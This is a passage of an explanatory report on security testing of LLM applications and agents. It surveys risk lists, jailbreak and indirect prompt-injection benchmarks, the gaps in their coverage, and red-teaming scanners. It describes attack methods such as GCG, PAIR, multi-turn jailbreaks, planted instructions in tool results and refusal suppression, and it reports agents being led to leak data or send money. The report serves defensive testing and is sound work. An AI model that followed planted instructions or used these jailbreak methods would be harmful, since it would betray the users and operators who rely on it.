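The survey predates most of today's agents, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Its findings may not apply to prompt injection, because anyone can send text to a public chatbot or email a company whose assistant reads the inbox. But the method is still useful. Before adopting an attack from a paper or benchmark, a team can check whether the attackers in its own threat model have the access the attack requires. For instance, a customer of the retailer can't directly use an attack that needs the model's internal parameters, although attackers can sometimes prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

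### What the published risk lists contribute

Published lists can remind a team of risks it has missed. Four of the best known do this in different ways.

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications on 3 August. Besides the risks described earlier, such as prompt injection and excessive agency, it lists supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data and models, and misinformation. It also lists "hidden context exposure", the disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that a system gives to the model but not to the user. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover this text, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The retailer might therefore learn more by checking its hidden instructions for passwords than by measuring how often an attacker can extract the instructions.

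*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list of risks for agents in December 2025. The risks include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and permissions, and poisoning the memory it keeps between sessions. Two others are that agents may receive false messages from other agents, and that people may approve harmful actions because an agent's explanation sounds convincing. A team that thinks only about chat windows could overlook these. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks are not theoretical, but they name a specific incident for only six of the ten. Microsoft, which was involved in reviewing the list, summarises it as showing that agents fail more through bad outcomes than through bad output. This is another reason to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

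MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is more detailed than either OWASP list and can help a team work out the steps of an attack. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2025) introduced three levels of evidence for classifying techniques. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. These levels help a team estimate likelihood, though a technique used against one company may not be possible against another.

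ATLAS also changes quickly, so a team should use the live catalogue instead of an old copy. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports a rise from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November. In May 2026, Cunningham (2026) announced more techniques and a filter for levels of evidence. MITRE (2026) has used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Testing a chokepoint can be worth the effort because a defence that works there may stop several attacks.

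The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), defines the main kinds of attack and mitigation. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the taxonomy covers the stage of a system's life at which an attack occurs and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Those are useful headings for describing the attacker in a test statement. The taxonomy is meant to provide a common language, so it helps most when a company, its supplier and an outside tester need to use the same terms. It does not rank risks for a particular company.

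None of these lists is a risk assessment, because their compilers don't know what data a company holds, what its systems can do or who would want to attack them. The order of the LLM list also depends on how much weight OWASP gave to votes and to incident data. The votes moved prompt injection up to first place and misinformation down. Invicti reports that misinformation came near the top of the incident data but near the bottom of the vote, and ended up seventh. Whatever the weighting, the retailer couldn't tell from the list whether to worry more about its chatbot or its coding agent.

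OWASP describes a top ten as "more for awareness" and says that the LLM list is deliberately incomplete. It also reports many cases of companies protecting themselves against threats that didn't matter to them. For example, a company doesn't need to stop attackers from reconstructing its training data if that data isn't sensitive. It is sensible for a team to write down its own risks before using the lists, then check whether each entry could occur in each system. The team can then write a test statement for each risk that could occur, and should give a reason that someone else can check for any it rules out.

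### Risks that need conventional security testing

Some test statements describe weaknesses in ordinary software, and sending more prompts to the model is a poor way to find them.

Access control is the clearest example. The document-search test above checks the search system directly, because a model that withholds confidential information in one test may still reveal it later. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending unauthorised tool requests straight to the software that is supposed to block them, without involving the model. If the only protection is an instruction to the model not to make such requests, an attacker may be able to override it through prompt injection. The retailer's refund system should itself reject any refund above the limit, even if the support agent requests it.

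Finding vulnerable dependencies, meaning outside code libraries with known flaws, also requires conventional tools, such as a program that checks an application's libraries against a database of those flaws. A jailbreak scanner usually can't find them. Grosse and colleagues found that the libraries used in AI projects were relevant to security.

The same applies to the servers that connect an agent to its tools. They may have familiar weaknesses such as SQL injection, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining AI red teaming with ordinary application testing. Conventional testers should also check whether attackers can steal the system's keys or alter its logs, and whether the search index still returns documents that have since been deleted or restricted.

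Some attacks require both penetration testing and AI testing. For instance, an attacker might use a flaw in a website to plant text in a database, and an agent might later read that text and act on it. A penetration tester could find the flaw without noticing what it allows the agent to do, while an AI tester who starts from the planted text might not investigate how it got there. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that the two testers work together. One test statement can cover the whole route from the website to the agent's action.

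## What the public benchmarks cover and what they leave out

Once the retailer has written its test statements, it can check whether anyone has already published a test for each risk. The best-known benchmarks concentrate on two risks, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. They differ in how they determine whether an attack succeeded and in whether they also measure performance on harmless requests. Older benchmarks may be saturated, meaning that almost every target gets close to the best possible score, so they can't show which of two models is safer.

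### Jailbreak benchmarks

AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT each contain a list of harmful requests, such as requests for malware. The tester disguises or rewrites these requests with a jailbreak method.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Attack methods | When an attack counts as successful | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | GCG, an automatic search method | The reply contains no standard refusal phrase | None |
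| HarmBench (2024) | 510, of which 110 use images | 18 methods | A model trained as a judge decides that the reply does what the request asked | None |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | GCG, handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request | A general language model judges the reply harmful | 100 |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | 17 methods, including translation and invented personas | A language model scores the reply from 0 to 1, with more for specific and convincing help | None |

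These rules can produce different results for the same reply. If a model answers a disguised request for malware with a soup recipe, the attack succeeds under AdvBench's rule because the reply contains no refusal. StrongREJECT would score the reply near zero because the recipe is useless to the attacker. Of the four benchmarks, only JailbreakBench would reveal that a model refuses everything, because it also includes harmless requests.

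Scores from 2023 and 2024 describe models that developers have since replaced. Developers have also had time to train newer models on the published requests. It is unclear how well the original request sets distinguish between models on sale in 2026, because recent comparisons tend to use newer attacks.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, also points out that HarmBench is single-turn by design, so the tester sends one message and judges one reply. The retailer's chatbot statement allows an attacker 20 messages, so a good HarmBench result would cover only the first exchange.

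### MLCommons and the newer jailbreak tests

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, has tried to separate the effect of a jailbreak from a model's general willingness to answer dangerous questions. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Testers first send 1,200 undisguised prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard and measure the share of acceptable replies, called the safe rate. They then apply a set of known jailbreak tactics to every prompt and measure the safe rate again with the same evaluator. The main result is the difference:

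Resilience Gap = safe rate without jailbreaks − safe rate with jailbreaks

A model with safe rates of 95% and 80% has a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap should be read alongside the two rates, because it is zero both for a model that refuses every prompt and for one that answers every prompt. The gap also doesn't measure how the model responds to ordinary customers, since both sets of prompts are hazardous.

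MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* distinguished among the 39 anonymous systems tested, and 35 of them got a lower grade with jailbreaks than without. None got a grade above "Good" for jailbreak resistance. "Good" sounds more reassuring than it is, because MLCommons grades systems relative to a reference system. On the published scale, it covers systems that give unsafe replies between about 8% and 23% of the time, so a "Good" system could fail against one attack in five.

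A buyer can't use these results to choose a supplier, because MLCommons hid the names and tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The evaluator also passed 17.1% of the unsafe replies and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones when Goel and colleagues checked it against human-labelled examples. MLCommons says these error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published version 0.7, which it describes as a method for classifying single-turn jailbreaks before testing them (MLCommons, 2026). Its benchmark page lists version 0.5 as a draft release. The consortium is also developing a standard for evaluating agent reliability, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

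FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures jailbreak resistance by the estimated cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber-attacks or biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the toolkit FAR.AI used to look for these jailbreaks, which automatically combines known techniques.

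Current models differ widely on this measure. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could find more jailbreaks. They also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The retailer could use the leaderboard to compare these four models' safeguards against serious misuse, but it would learn little about false promises of refunds.

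Images need their own tests because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be dangerous together. For example, MLCommons' image track includes a photograph of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?". The track has 400 prompts in five hazard categories and is at an earlier stage than the text benchmark. *A Factorized Benchmark for Disentangling Multimodal Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces MMJailBench, which varies the harmful goal, the wording, the content of the image and the place where the instruction appears. The 16 models tested had very uneven weaknesses, with cyber abuse, economic harm, privacy violations and deception among the most vulnerable areas.

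### Benchmarks for indirect prompt injection

InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases. In each one, a user makes an ordinary request to an agent, and a prewritten tool result contains an attacker's instruction. In 510 cases the instruction would harm the user directly, and in 544 it would steal data. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Because the tool results are prewritten, the agent doesn't carry out a full task, so the benchmark can't measure whether a defence stops the agent from doing its normal work.

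*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on InjecAgent. With no defence, GPT-4o followed only 8.3% of the basic attacks. It followed even fewer of the "enhanced" ones (3.8%), probably because they looked too obviously malicious. InjecAgent left GPT-4o so little room for improvement that the benchmark is unlikely to distinguish between current models.

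AgentDojo tests more of what an agent does by putting it in a simulated bank, travel service, office or Slack workspace, where its tool calls change the records. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. A program checks the records and tool calls to see whether the agent completed the task, the attacker's goal, both or neither. AgentDojo reports the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the ASR.

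*SecOPD* (2026) gives 949 pairs for version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo, while Iyer and colleagues give 629, the size of the original version, so anyone comparing two AgentDojo scores should check that they come from the same version. The overall rate depends heavily on the office suite, which has 560 of the 949 pairs, so a bank would learn more from the separate result for the 144 banking pairs.

Measuring how well an agent does its ordinary work can change the verdict on a defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a prompt-injection detector on τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents that includes retail customer service, after adding attacks that try to steal data. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 52% to 7%.

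#### Saturation and faults

A simple defence can stop AgentDojo's standard attacks, which succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o about 58% of the time. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a second language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. None of the attacks then succeeded, though the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83% to 74%. When the researchers tried stronger attacks on the Slack suite, including some that adapted to the defence, about 30% succeeded. The defence had helped, but the earlier success rate of zero was also due to the weakness of the benchmark's attacks.

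Agent Security Bench (400 test cases) has more serious faults. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, even if the agent did not choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%. The benchmark's measure of how well agents do ordinary work is also unreliable, because a model can get full marks by calling every available tool.

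Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails its task even if it ignores the attacker. Some of the benchmark's checks also mark a completed task as a failure if the agent sent an extra message. After researchers corrected these problems, GPT-4o completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that testers stop relying on InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench scores and use their corrected version of AgentDojo instead. They have an interest in the results because they were promoting their own defence. They also overstate its success, claiming in the abstract that it achieved perfect security on all four benchmarks they used, although 16% of the attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded. Their criticisms of the benchmarks are easier to trust because anyone can check them against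 the published test cases.

AgentDojo can still reveal differences between models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports substantial variation in the behaviour of 13 models from six providers. But a model may score well because it failed to act, rather than because it resisted the attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on 130 AgentDojo pairs with its default instructions. The researchers found in the records that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. They then instructed it to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction was less likely to be mistaken for resistance.

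#### Newer agent benchmarks

Several newer benchmarks offer more realistic tasks or stronger attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two with more realistic tasks. AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended, and DTap has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields, modelled on services such as Google Workspace and PayPal.

AutoDojo takes its tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but a language model writes the planted text and revises it based on how often it succeeds against the target. On GPT-4o-mini, one detector blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28% of AutoDojo's succeed. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the action open, for example by telling an agent to do whatever an email asks. The retailer's coding agent faces a similar risk when a developer tells it to fix whatever a bug report describes.

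Model developers have begun to use adaptive attacks too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports results on Siren AgentDojo, which keeps AgentDojo's 949 scenarios but lets an attacker model revise each attack up to six times. These results aren't comparable with those from the fixed attacks, although a press release could call both "AgentDojo".

Other new benchmarks apply the same kind of attack to a particular industry. *NetInjectBench* (2026), for example, covers agents that run computer networks. It may suit a telecoms company well, but several other benchmarks already test for the same risk.

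### An audit of what the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues used their survey of 932 papers to check which kinds of attack public benchmarks test. They arranged 507 types of attack in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's targets, and the six columns are techniques, which they defined by the defence that each one gets past. They then read the documentation of three benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and marked the cells that each one tests:

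| Attacker's target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or audio | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Control of the system or its tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Confidential information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
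| Disruption of the service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

"Partly" means the benchmark includes only a few methods of that kind. At most 6 of the 24 cells (25%) have any coverage, and only 4 do without the partly covered ones. None of the three benchmarks covers disruption of the service or attacks on model internals, nor do AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which the researchers checked separately.

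Attacks in the bottom row can raise a service's costs or reduce its capacity. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another reduced a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. An evaluator that checks only the replies would miss the first attack because the answers are correct. To detect these attacks, a benchmark has to record token counts, response time and cost, and none of the six does.

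The last column covers attacks on how a model works internally. One method, which suppresses the words a model would use to begin a refusal, succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 69% for GCG. Most of these tests need access to the model's inner workings, so the retailer would have to rely on its supplier for them. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have to do the tests itself. But some attacks in the column work from outside the model. For example, certain text at the start of a request can make a service that chooses between models send the request to a more expensive one.

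### Problems with the audit

In the paper's own table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cell with either. This contradicts the paper's claim that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells". InjecAgent and AgentDojo also test tool hijacking and data theft through planted text, although the paper says no benchmark covers these growing threats.

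The 25% figure counts every cell equally, although some cells contain more than a hundred types of attack and others contain none. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or about 80%, so by that measure the benchmarks cover most of what researchers have studied. Iyer and colleagues reply that counting types of attack favors benchmarks that test popular subjects. Service disruption has only 27 types in their grid, but that may be because few people have studied it.

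Their argument is persuasive up to a point, but equal weighting measures danger no better, because a company may face a serious threat in one cell and none in another. The list of empty cells, which a company can compare with its own risks, is more useful than either percentage.

The grid's cell for stealing information through planted text contains no attack types, which the researchers attribute to a gap in the papers they collected. Yet they count the cell as covered, and InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases for it. The missing attack types don't affect the number of covered cells, because the researchers matched benchmarks to cells by hand, but they do make the number of attack types in a cell only a rough guide.

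The audit also covers only six of about two hundred benchmarks. It leaves out Agent Security Bench, AgentDyn, DTap and the MLCommons benchmark, among others. Many of the omitted benchmarks would fall into cells that already have coverage, but the researchers have shown only that the six they examined don't test service disruption. They sometimes write as if no benchmark tests it.

A likely exception is BenchOverflow (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), which measures how plain-text prompts make models generate excessive output. Iyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks exist, but don't include it among the benchmarks they audit. It covers only part of the row, since excessive output is just one way to disrupt a service. An agent that repeats expensive tool calls could run up a large bill even if its replies are very short.

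The researchers work for a security vendor, which may benefit if buyers think that free benchmarks aren't enough. They note that private test suites may cover more cells, but they don't examine any. They have released the grid and the classifications, so others can check them or add benchmarks. Solanke, who has no obvious connection to the company, provides some support for the audit. He concludes from a separate catalogue that the best-known benchmarks cluster around familiar risks, while newer or more specialised ones cover several risks that matter in deployment.

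### More benchmarks without more coverage

A company can therefore run several benchmarks and learn about very few of its risks. If the retailer ran AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, it would cover only four cells, because the first three test nothing that HarmBench doesn't. HarmBench and AgentDojo together would cover all six, so adding InjecAgent would not increase coverage.

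Two benchmarks in the same cell can still be worth running, because a second set of requests with a different evaluator may show that a surprising result was a mistake. The cells also don't capture every difference between tests. AgentDojo, unlike InjecAgent, also measures how well an agent does ordinary work. But the retailer should run the second benchmark to check a result, and shouldn't count it as protection against another risk.

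The empty cells include risks that matter to the retailer. A customer might type an instruction into the chat window to make the support agent issue a refund. That attack overrides instructions to gain control of a tool, and none of the six benchmarks tests it. They also don't test whether planted text can make a system produce harmful content. For example, a product review could make the public chatbot insult customers.

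A benchmark's category names can make its coverage look wider than it is. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 prompts, ten for each risk on an OWASP list, and asked models whether each prompt was safe. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 90% for "unbounded consumption", meaning it labelled nine of the ten prompts unsafe. The researchers did not measure how much computing time those prompts would use, or inspect any supplier's software for the "supply chain" category. Their results may help someone choose a filter for incoming prompts, but readers could easily mistake a table listing all ten OWASP risks for a full security test.

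The table below lists candidate benchmarks for each type of risk. "None found" means that no benchmark named so far clearly tests the risk, though a specialised one may exist.

| Type of risk | Candidate benchmark | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in a single text message | HarmBench for the range of methods; JailbreakBench if harmless requests matter | Both date from 2024 |
| Jailbreak for help with weapons or cyber-attacks | AI Security Leaderboard | Results for only four models |
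| Jailbreak of a chatbot over several messages | None found | AgentLAB tests long attacks, but on agents |
| Jailbreak through an image | MMJailBench; MLCommons' image track | Neither tests audio |
| Typed instructions that override the system's own | CyberSecEval's prompt-injection tests | They don't include the company's own tools |
| Typed instructions that make an agent misuse a tool | None found | – |
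| Planted text that makes an agent misuse a tool or leak data | Corrected AgentDojo; AutoDojo for adaptive attacks | Simulated tools may differ from the company's |
| Planted text that makes a system produce harmful content | None found | – |
| Attacks on groups of agents | TAMAS | The company's agents may be connected differently |
| Excessively long output | BenchOverflow | Doesn't cover repeated tool calls |
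| Slow service or high bills from other causes | None found | – |
| Attacks on model internals | None found | Mostly a concern for those who run their own model |
| Search results that a user has no permission to see | None found | Needs a conventional access-control test |
| Outcomes specific to one company, such as a false promise of a refund | None found | Depends on the company's own policies |

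## How scanners and red-teaming frameworks differ

Scanners and red-teaming frameworks can fill some of the gaps in the benchmarks, since many let testers describe the target or write their own attacks. They differ most in how much of that work the tester has to do.

### Seven tools compared

The seven tools below come from NVIDIA (garak), Microsoft (PyRIT), OpenAI (Promptfoo), the company Giskard, Meta (CyberSecEval), the UK's AI Security Institute (Inspect) and the Chinese technology company Tencent (AI-Infra-Guard).

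| Tool | What the user supplies | Where the attacks come from | How it judges the result | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | The name of a model, or a connection to an application | A large library of prewritten attacks; an attacker model for some tests | Mostly rules; a judge model for some tests | Failure rates, a log of every attempt and a list of successful attacks |
| PyRIT | Goals, and instructions for the attacking and judging models | An attacker model, or the user's own prompts in translated or disguised form | A judge model, a content filter or the user's own rules | Conversations and success rates |
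| Promptfoo | A configuration file that describes the target and the tests | Plugins that generate attacks; the user's own test cases | Automated grading | Graded results; dashboards in the paid version |
| Giskard (open source) | A connection to the target and a description of it | Prewritten prompts; an attacker model that reads the description | Rules or a judge model | A web page of failures, with reasons |
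| CyberSecEval | A model | Prewritten attacks and programming tasks | Pattern matching | Success rates and a log of every attempt |
| Inspect | Test data, and code for custom tests | The test set that the user chooses | The scoring rule of that test set | Scores and logs |
| AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner | A folder of instructions and scripts for an agent | None, since it only reads the files | A language model | A list of suspected risks |

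Some of these details may be out of date, because Brokman and colleagues tested 2024 versions of PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes PyRIT and Promptfoo more recently. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers all work for Dreadnode, which has a competing product, though Dheekonda also co-wrote the paper that introduced PyRIT.

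Garak needs the least preparation. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a user can start a scan by naming a model. Garak then runs its probes, each of which sends one kind of attack, and applies the evaluators recommended for each. It can also connect to any application that returns text or structured data over the web.

The number of responses in a garak report can make a test look more extensive than it was. As of December 2024, garak collected ten responses to each prompt by default, so 840 responses could come from only 84 different prompts. According to the software directory AppSec Santa, a 2026 release added confidence intervals, which show how much a success rate might vary by chance.

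### Testing conversations and agents

The retailer's chatbot test needs a tool that can hold a 20-message conversation. In PyRIT, an attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and a judge model checks whether the attack has succeeded. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the exchange reaches a limit.

Garak can do this too, with a probe called GOAT. By default, GOAT picks five harmful requests at random from JailbreakBench and sends up to five messages for each, according to garak's documentation. Two default scans may therefore test different requests. The retailer would have to raise the limit to 20 messages and replace the requests with its own attack goal, a false promise of a refund. It would also need to give the judge new criteria, because the standard ones are for jailbreaks and don't mention refund policies.

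Other settings can hide successful attacks. GOAT can collect several replies at each step and follow each as a separate branch of the conversation. If the tester sets it to stop only when every branch has ended, it may leave out a jailbreak that worked on just one. The developers warn about this in the documentation and also recommend using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a shared model may miss successful attacks.

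Garak's Agent Breaker probe tests whether typed instructions can make an agent misuse its tools, a risk that no benchmark in the previous section covered. The user describes the agent's purpose and tools or lets the probe query the agent for them. An attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts to exploit it, using the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one.

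garak's documentation calls this a "multi-turn" probe, but each attempt starts a new conversation. The probe is adaptive, yet it would miss an attack that gains an agent's trust over ten messages. It also attacks through the conversation, so the retailer would need another test for instructions hidden in a customer's ticket. If the agent leaves a tool off its list when the probe asks, the probe may never test that tool.

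A second model judges from the agent's responses whether the attack worked, so the retailer would have to check the results against its payment records. GOAT and Agent Breaker are off by default, so garak runs them only if the user selects them.

### The first hands-on comparison

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues, a team at Fujitsu Research, published what they describe as the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models with about 5,000 prompts in total. They also labelled 1,045 responses by hand to find out how often the scanners' evaluators were right. The attack success rates for jailbreaks varied enormously:

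| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o looks seven times as vulnerable with garak as with Giskard. Of the four models, GPT-4o has the lowest attack success rate with Giskard, while Llama 3 has the lowest with the other three scanners. A company choosing the safest model could therefore pick a different one depending on which scanner it used.

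These figures can't be used to rank the scanners, because their attacks and evaluators differed. Garak's jailbreaks included role-play prompts, encoded text and a set of plain harmful questions. Giskard's included a test that adds control characters to an input and checks whether the output changes much. Garak and CyberSecEval evaluated responses mostly by matching patterns, while PyRIT used a judge model.

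Evaluator errors alone don't seem to explain the gap. Brokman and colleagues give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for garak and 9 for PyRIT for jailbreaks on GPT-4o. Even if both results were off by the full margin, garak's rate would be at least 38% and PyRIT's at most 18%. The attacks must also have differed in strength, at least against this model.

Comparing the evaluators requires giving all four the same responses, and comparing the attacks requires judging all the responses with one reliable evaluator. Brokman and colleagues did neither in their main comparison. They still conclude from garak's high success rates that its attacks are of the highest quality, although those rates come from garak's own evaluators.

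#### How often the evaluators were wrong

The worst error rate was 37%, for one of garak's evaluators. The researchers give several examples of how such errors happen:

- Giskard's rule-based evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. It passed a response in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content.
- Garak's evaluator expected a certain name followed by a colon. The model used the name without the colon, and the evaluator missed the successful attack.
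- A judge model recognised harmful advice in a response but passed it because another part of the response contained a refusal.
- Giskard generated a requirement that the target should offer a way to report problems. The target correctly refused to help with hacking, but Giskard marked the response as a failure because it didn't meet this irrelevant requirement.

The first three mistakes make a target look safer than it is, and the last makes it look less safe, so a buyer can't tell from a high error rate whether the reported success rate is too high or too low. Brokman and colleagues left out responses they found ambiguous, so the evaluators may make more mistakes in ordinary use. *When Scanners Lie* by Erez and colleagues also covers such mistakes.

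The study found PyRIT's evaluator the most reliable, but the figures seem wrong. Some of its margins of error are between 0.01% and 0.2%, yet the researchers labelled only 165 of PyRIT's attacks, so a single mistake would amount to about 0.6%. The study may have printed fractions with a percent sign, in which case 0.2% should be 20% and PyRIT's evaluator would be about as reliable as Giskard's.

PyRIT's results also show why a single success rate can't represent a scanner. Against GPT-4o, its single-message jailbreaks succeeded 9% of the time and its multi-turn attacks 45%. But there were only 20 multi-turn attacks, and on Mistral Small they did worse than the single messages (19% versus 30%).

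Brokman and colleagues recommend that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A scanner whose evaluator fell below it for one type of attack would not count as testing for that type, even if the scanner's library contained hundreds of prompts for it. Such a minimum would be more useful to buyers than a count of attacks, since a successful attack that the evaluator misses adds nothing to the report.

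### From ready-to-use to do-it-yourself

Brokman and colleagues place the four scanners on a spectrum from "ready-to-use" to "do-it-yourself". They put garak near the ready-to-use end because it had the widest range of attacks but few options for changing them. CyberSecEval is there too, for teams mainly concerned with AI-written code. Giskard allows more customisation because a user can describe the target in ordinary language and the scanner writes attacks to fit. PyRIT is at the do-it-yourself end because testers need considerable skill at writing prompts to use its flexibility.

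The researchers suggest ready-to-use tools for large companies with many different AI systems, and do-it-yourself tools for companies with a single product. This is a sensible starting point, but some companies, like the retailer, could use both. The retailer's four systems share a model, so it would benefit from one broad scan of that model. It would also need custom tests for false refund promises and stolen passwords, however many systems it had.

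In their 2024 versions, PyRIT and Giskard could test in languages other than English, while garak and CyberSecEval could not. Only garak and CyberSecEval tested whether models would write insecure or malicious code.

Scanners and frameworks have become harder to tell apart since 2024. Garak now lets testers supply their own goals and rewrite the instructions for GOAT's attacker model, so it is more customisable but still has its library. It remains popular for a first scan. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends it to a team that has just built an internal chatbot and wants to test the chatbot on hardware the team already owns.

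Promptfoo, which the 2024 study mentions but doesn't test, falls somewhere between scanners and red-teaming frameworks. Its users describe tests in a configuration file, which takes less programming than PyRIT and makes it easy to repeat the same test after a change. Inspect leaves more of the work to testers, who supply their own data.

### What commercial platforms add

Commercial platforms mainly sell attacks adapted to the customer's system, and software that helps a team manage the results. Free scanners already provide the basic attacks. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that Promptfoo therefore has to earn its money from dashboards, team workflows, managed operation and continuous monitoring. A company with one chatbot may need none of these, but they could save a company that tests fifty systems every month a lot of work.

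Giskard Hub, Giskard's paid platform, uses the description of an agent, its tools and its knowledge base to write attacks, according to the release notes *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025). It also generates expected answers from the knowledge base. If the retailer uploaded its refund policy, the platform could check the chatbot's promises against it, although an outdated policy or a misreading by the model would produce wrong expected answers.

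The platform also covers some of the risks that have no benchmark. It includes attacks that try to exhaust a system's resources, and Giskard's *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* describes a probe that tries to make an agent open records without permission. According to Giskard's *Release Notes*, users can check what an agent did after any turn of a conversation. This would let the retailer detect a false promise in the twelfth message even if the chatbot withdrew it in the thirteenth.

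A vendor's description of its own free version can be unreliable. In *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*, Giskard says its open-source scanner offers basic testing with "nine static detectors", while its paid version has more than 40 probes and attackers that adapt. But when Brokman and colleagues used the open-source scanner in 2024, most of its detectors used language models to write attacks and judge the responses. The paid version may well be better, but the difference is smaller than Giskard's comparison suggests.

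Larger suppliers build testing into the platforms where customers create their agents. IBM, for instance, provides commands that list available attacks and plan and run test scenarios. Testing an agent where it was built is convenient, but it means the same supplier provides both the system and the test.

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial platform's full attack library, the instructions given to its judge model or that model's error rate. The vendor may change any of these between two scans, so a better result may not mean that the target improved. If the platform exports each attack with the response, customers can check some of the verdicts themselves, but they can't tell from the export how the target would respond to attacks that the platform didn't send.

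Numbered risk labels in reports can also cause confusion. Giskard's "OWASP LLM 06" refers to excessive agency, which was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list but is third on the 2026 list. When comparing reports from different tools, it is safer to match risks by name than by number.

### Agents that choose and run the attacks

Some newer tools use an agent to plan and run tests. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a model will write malware. The agent chooses attacks, writes a program to run them, collects the results and prepares a report. The tester can then ask for changes, such as longer conversations.

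Dheekonda and colleagues describe such an agent, built at Dreadnode. It can choose from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods. Testers can inspect the programs it writes and run them again, which makes it easier to compare two versions of a target than if the agent made new choices each time.

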